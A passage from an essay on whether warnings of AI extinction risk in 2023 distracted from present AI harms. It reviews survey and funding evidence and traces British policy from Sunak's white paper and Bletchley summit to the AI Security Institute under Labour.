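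This was in one respect a tougher test than reading the BBC, because participants saw five alarming headlines in a row and no critics, whereas the BBC's report of 30 May gave several critics space. But participants saw the headlines in a single sitting, while the BBC's audience heard about the subject for weeks. Participants could also rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, whereas a news programme has only one lead story and a foundation has a limited budget. Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of alertness to present ones.

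### Money and regulation

Swoboda and colleagues, most of them philosophers, looked at the institutions that the experiments leave out. They reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
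- It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract from the harms AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They are persuasive on investment. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than warnings of extinction do. On executives, they note that powerful industries have long dominated policy debates, usually by playing down the risks they create, as tobacco companies did. On politicians, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

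The paper's case is weakest where it discusses companies. It mentions that Google's chief executive called biased output from its image generator "unacceptable", and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. Neither example is much evidence of how companies talk about extinction to ministers or the public, which was Hare's concern. Risto Uuk, the second author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

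They concede that some distraction is possible. Removing biased material from training data, for example, might reduce present harms but do nothing to prevent extinction, so anyone with limited money would have to choose which to fund. Hendrycks's reply does not cover cases like this.

They rely on Grunewald for evidence about attention and funding. In 2023 Grunewald looked for signs that the spring's warnings had hurt work on present harms. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown, and funders had kept giving. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in its previous grant, in 2021. Copyright was a possible exception. After Grunewald allowed for interest in AI generally, searches for copyright tended to fall as interest in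 existential risk rose.

This evidence is useful but not strong. Interest in AI in general was growing after ChatGPT, so present harms could have gained attention even if the warnings reduced how much they gained. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so August 2023 may have been too early to see any damage.

European lawmakers were not obviously distracted by talk of extinction. Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, told the Fortune journalist Vanham (2023) in July that existential risks were real and "should not be underestimated but not over-debated either". He said the law concentrated on everyday life. But the European Commission had proposed it in 2021, two years before the warnings, so its priorities were already largely fixed. Britain had no comparable law under way and is harder to judge.

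### What the public worried about

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that extinction was a poor way of getting people to act, which would be surprising if it had captured the public's attention. In October 2025 they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

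Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth. Each theme had only three messages, and a single badly received one lowered the average for mental health. The result is more credible because Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction seriously and want public pressure for regulation. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think it will work better. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since the CAIS statement.

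Fear that AI could cause human extinction did spread in Britain in 2023, but from a low base. Since 2016, YouGov (2023) has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Robots or AI were chosen by 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in the poll published just after the CAIS statement. Nuclear war was still far ahead at 55%, followed by climate change at 38% and pandemics at 29%. People were no more likely than the year before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime. The share who wanted the government to make contingency plans for threats from AI rose by 20 points in a year, to 64%.

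In a separate survey at about the same time, YouGov asked people what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 17% gave an answer to do with the apocalypse, while 52% mentioned everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society. This suggests that a month of warnings had not made people forget their present concerns.

For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults a similar question in the summer of 2024 but gave them no list to choose from. They estimate that 9% of the public would name AI, against 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. A list reminds people of dangers they would not have thought of themselves, so the lower figure for AI does not mean that the fear had halved since 2023. Elsey and Moss also suggest that some people may think of AI but leave it out because they worry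 about looking silly.

More recent British surveys find that both kinds of worry are widespread. In December 2025, 75% of Britons told YouGov they were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity, though agreeing with this is much easier than naming AI as a likely cause of extinction. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people in the UK are worried about AI's economic effects, and six in ten think it will destroy more jobs than it creates.

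An American poll suggests that even people who expect AI to cause extinction may not treat it as a priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

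## How the Sunak government responded

Rishi Sunak's government was already considering existential risk when the CAIS statement came out. It had mentioned the risk in a policy paper in March 2023, and Sunak had discussed it with the heads of three AI companies six days before CAIS published their names as signatories. The statement came near the end of a shift in government policy between March and June, from leaving AI to existing regulators to planning a world summit on its dangers.

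### Light regulation and a taskforce

The UK government presented its white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, to Parliament on 29 March 2023, about a month before Hinton left Google. It planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection and financial services, would apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of contesting decisions. The government expected to pass a law later requiring regulators to take account of the principles, unless the arrangement worked well enough without one.

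The white paper's rules depended on what people used AI for. Ministers gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when summarising an article than when giving medical advice. This approach suits a present harm such as biased lending, because a regulator already oversees lenders. It is poorly suited to the extinction risk Hinton described, because that risk comes from the system itself, whatever its users want from it, and no British regulator was responsible for it.

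The government had already proposed a central team to monitor risks that fell between regulators, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. It also said that a pro-innovation approach meant tolerating some risk.

The Spring Budget had promised a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Inside Privacy's *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* describes its original purpose as developing Britain's capabilities in the technology. By late May ministers were also describing it as a way to improve AI safety. In June they appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth to chair it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* puts safety research first. The initial budget remained £100 million throughout.

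### From Downing Street to Washington

Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei on 24 May. Their joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". It does not indicate how likely anyone thought those threats were. The companies agreed to work with the taskforce and discussed voluntary safety measures with Sunak. The meeting also covered international co-operation, which Sunak had discussed with the other G7 leaders in Hiroshima earlier that month.

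Two days later the Guardian reported that Sunak was considering tighter rules because the white paper was already out of date, according to CryptoSlate's *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak considering new rules to regulate AI*.

*AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that Sunak retweeted the CAIS statement after its publication on 30 May. The BBC quoted his reply to reporters at length. He began with AI's benefits, saying it had recently helped paralysed people to walk and discovered new antibiotics, but added that it had to be developed safely. He said he had met the company heads the week before to discuss "guardrails" and what type of regulation would keep people safe. He knew that reports of existential risk would worry people, he said, and wanted them "to be reassured that the government is looking very carefully at this".

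Sunak did not say whether he believed the warning, and he announced nothing new. His main evidence that the government had the risk under control was a meeting with three of the people who had just signed the warning.

Sunak had larger plans for his visit to Washington the following week. The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, warns Sunak adviser* reported that Sunak wanted Britain to host a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and would propose a research body like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The UK government's announcement on 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions neither proposal. It promises a summit on AI safety in Britain that autumn, where governments, companies and researchers would agree on ways to evaluate and monitor the most significant risks.

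The announcement quotes only Sunak and five business executives, including Hassabis and Amodei. Much of it is about investment, including Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters and the new London offices of OpenAI and Anthropic.

On 12 June Sunak told a technology conference in London that the three companies would give the government "early or priority access" to their models. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that his staff were still working out what this meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine how the models worked internally. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property, and officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake. The government settled for testing the models through a chat interface, and the companies promised not to keep logs of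 the tests.

### Matt Clifford's two years

Matt Clifford, speaking in a personal capacity, told the BBC on 2 May that Hinton's announcement "underlines the rate at which AI capabilities are accelerating". He chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency and ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in people starting technology companies. By early June he was advising Sunak on the taskforce, and newspapers treated his opinions as news from Downing Street.

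In an interview with TalkTV, Matt Clifford, an adviser to Sunak, made separate claims about misuse and extinction. He said people could already use AI to create "new recipes for bio weapons" or launch large cyberattacks, and that the models he expected in two years' time could lead to threats that might "kill many humans – not all humans". He connected extinction with an intelligence greater than our own, and said two years was "the bullish end of the spectrum" for its arrival. Asked for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity, he said, "I think it is not zero."

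The Independent's headline combined "kill many humans" with "within two years" and left out "not all humans". The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (5 June 2023) more carefully described what AI might have "the capability" to do in two years. Verdict's *AI could kill many humans in next two years, warns Sunak adviser* got the adviser's answer on extinction backwards, reporting that he put the chance at "zero" while also telling readers that society might have just two years to save the world.

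Clifford responded on Twitter that the risks were real but that there was "a wide range of views and a lot of nuance here". He also said the headlines did not reflect his views, according to the IET's *AI advances could put human lives at risk, Prime Minister's adviser warns*. This was a fair objection, since he was describing what models might make possible, not forecasting mass deaths by 2025. But he had mentioned both the killing and the two years himself, in a single sentence, and The Independent used the word "could".

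By November he sounded calmer than he had in June. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he told MPs that the government considered the risk from existing models "relatively low" and that nobody yet knew whether they could help someone plan a biological attack from start to finish. This did not quite contradict his June remarks about a recipe, since a recipe is only part of such a plan.

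Not all ministers shared his emphasis. Paul Scully, the technology minister, told an industry conference on 6 June that people who talked only about a "Terminator-style scenario" would miss the good AI was already doing in medical research and on climate change.

Labour, then in opposition, wanted stricter control than the government did. It called for ministers to bar companies from working on advanced AI without a licence. Lucy Powell, the shadow culture secretary, compared this to how Britain licenses medicines and nuclear power. The proposal went further than Bengio's call for companies to register, because a government can refuse a licence before anyone builds the system.

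### Alarm or advice

In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells (2023) wrote on 7 June that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as "in a state of panic" after the one-sentence statement, just as Sunak announced his summit. The announcement lends some support to the idea that the warnings prompted him to act, because it cites the experts' warning from the week before.

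Existential risk was in the white paper in March and on the agenda in Downing Street on 24 May, and the Guardian had reported a possible change of policy by 26 May, so the statement published on 30 May cannot have caused any of these. Earlier warnings could have contributed, since the pause letter and Hinton's interviews both came before the Downing Street meeting. ChatGPT may have mattered more than any of these warnings. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes its release as the event that made people doubt whether light regulation would be enough.

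The decision to hold a summit is harder to date. The government announced it eight days after the statement, which is little time to plan a world summit but enough to promise one with no venue or date. Two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting on 24 May told TIME that Sunak invited the executives to the summit that day. If so, the plan was older than the statement. But they also said he asked the executives why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, which CAIS had not yet published. He may have known about it in advance, or the sources may have merged two conversations, so their account is weak evidence of what was said at the meeting.

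Clifford told MPs that Sunak had acted because existing models had surprised even their makers, and because companies were about to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones. He did not give public alarm as a reason. One would expect the prime minister's representative to give this account, but it does fit the order of events.

The companies and advisers probably influenced the government more than public alarm did, and the public statement probably made a summit easier to announce. These influences overlapped, because the three executives who briefed Sunak in private also signed the statement.

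### From Bletchley to the present

By October Sunak had adopted the CAIS sentence almost word for word. City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reports that he said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and that he also defended Britain's reluctance to "rush to regulate". He could hold both positions because the CAIS sentence contains no demand for legislation.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, on 1 and 2 November. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI and commissioned a scientific report with Bengio as its chair. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme dangers before release. China took no part in that agreement. Clifford said Chinese companies did not serve Western customers and that governments had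 always meant to keep the session for close allies.

Sunak also turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release, according to TIME. It could look for dangers but not certify that a model was safe, and it often kept its results private. It relied on AI companies to co-operate voluntarily, because no law required them to.

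This programme covered present harms at first. The Bletchley agenda included bias and election interference, and when the committee's chairman asked whether unacceptable bias counted as a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it did. But before the summit the government had dismissed a board of eight independent advisers once expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of AI, The Record reported in *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The dismissal is some of the better British evidence for the distraction argument, although it does not show that concern about extinction was the reason.

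Labour won the 2024 election after promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* summed up the change in the institute's subject matter as "Stops worrying about bias", and described it as a move towards the United States. The two countries had just rejected an international agreement at a summit in Paris. By this account, security and diplomacy displaced bias under a different government, nearly two years after the extinction warnings.

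The promised law on powerful models has still not appeared. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October 2026 that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, which is a present harm. For the most advanced systems, the UK government offers only to consider new measures through a cyber security bill, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). These might include reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and protection for hospitals and utilities against AI that escapes human oversight. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks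 they should cover.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle he wants other countries to support during Britain's presidency of the G20 next year. He read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the letter, in which the institute warns that companies are now using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

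Burnham's principle is not yet backed by law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published twelve days before he spoke, lists ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. These include the government's lack of statutory power to demand access to a model for testing or to stop a company from releasing one.
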